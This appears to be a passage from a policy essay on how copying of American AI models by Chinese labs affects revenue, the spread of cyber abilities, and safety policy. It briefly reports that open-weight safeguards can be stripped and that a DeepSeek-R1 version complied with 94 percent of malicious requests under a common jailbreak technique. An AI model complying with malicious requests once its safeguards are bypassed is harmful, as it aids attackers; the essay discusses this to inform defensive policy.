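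So far, copying has not stopped the leading companies from growing. Karpf notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Fortune reported in November that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. It made an operating loss that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic grew this much in the same year that it counted tens of millions of exchanges by distillers.

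The Chinese companies earn much less. Lambert reports that Z.ai's sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, helped by customers who run its models on their own machines. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Lambert also writes that demand for American models remained massive even though the companies took months to release them.

Cheap open-weight models are nevertheless winning some customers. Ding points out that the American search company Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, which Cursor has also built on. In May, Anthropic said that businesses were slower to adopt open-weight models than closed ones. But Anthropic competes with those models, and stronger ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have come out since. Anthropic's claim also weakens its complaint about lost returns, because it would lose few sales to copies that few businesses use.

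The evidence so far suggests that copying lowers the price of abilities that are a few months old more than it discourages companies from developing new ones. That could change if most customers decided older abilities were good enough. Companies have committed enormous sums to future computing because they expect customers to keep paying for the best model, and could not easily cancel those commitments.

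If copying made it less profitable to be first, companies would also have less reason to rush out new models. That would be a benefit, since commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse, as Amodei says, but companies would also have less money for safety research. Policymakers who want both a faster American industry and a slower race therefore can't count all revenue lost to copying as harm.

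### If dangerous abilities spread within months

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of how quickly a dangerous ability can spread. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios reports that this score was better than those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on a harder test of exploiting real flaws, and broader comparisons put it six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the CyberGym result alone exaggerates how close it was. But a safety plan that assumed a gap of several years would have failed by any of these measures.

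Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and some Chinese models are released with weak ones. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

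Safety policy should therefore treat a lead as a fixed period in which to prepare. If an ability spreads after 5 months and a hospital needs 9 months to repair its systems, the hospital is exposed for 4 months. Extending the lead to 8 months would cut this to 1 month, but so would helping the hospital finish its repairs in 6 months. Faster repairs also protect the hospital against models built without copying. This is a reason to give defenders early access to strong models, including defenders in allied countries and small organisations that the first partner programmes tend to miss.

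Governments also need protections that work no matter whose model an attacker uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* points to companies that make DNA to order and screen customers' requests for known pathogens. This screening can stop someone who got instructions from an open-weight model with no safeguards. The paper also proposes tracking advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists, and protecting model weights against theft. Chip tracking works better against groups that want to train or run very large models than against those that need only a small one, and Lambert expects models with dangerous cyber abilities to keep getting smaller.

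If a Chinese developer copies an American model and keeps the result private, only one more company gains the ability, but if it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware does. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, and Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one of them takes the danger seriously enough to release a model in stages. American access controls can't determine what these companies publish. An agreement with China on tests that a model must pass before anyone releases its weights could do more to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals than delaying distillation by another few months, and neither country would have to trust the other with its best models.
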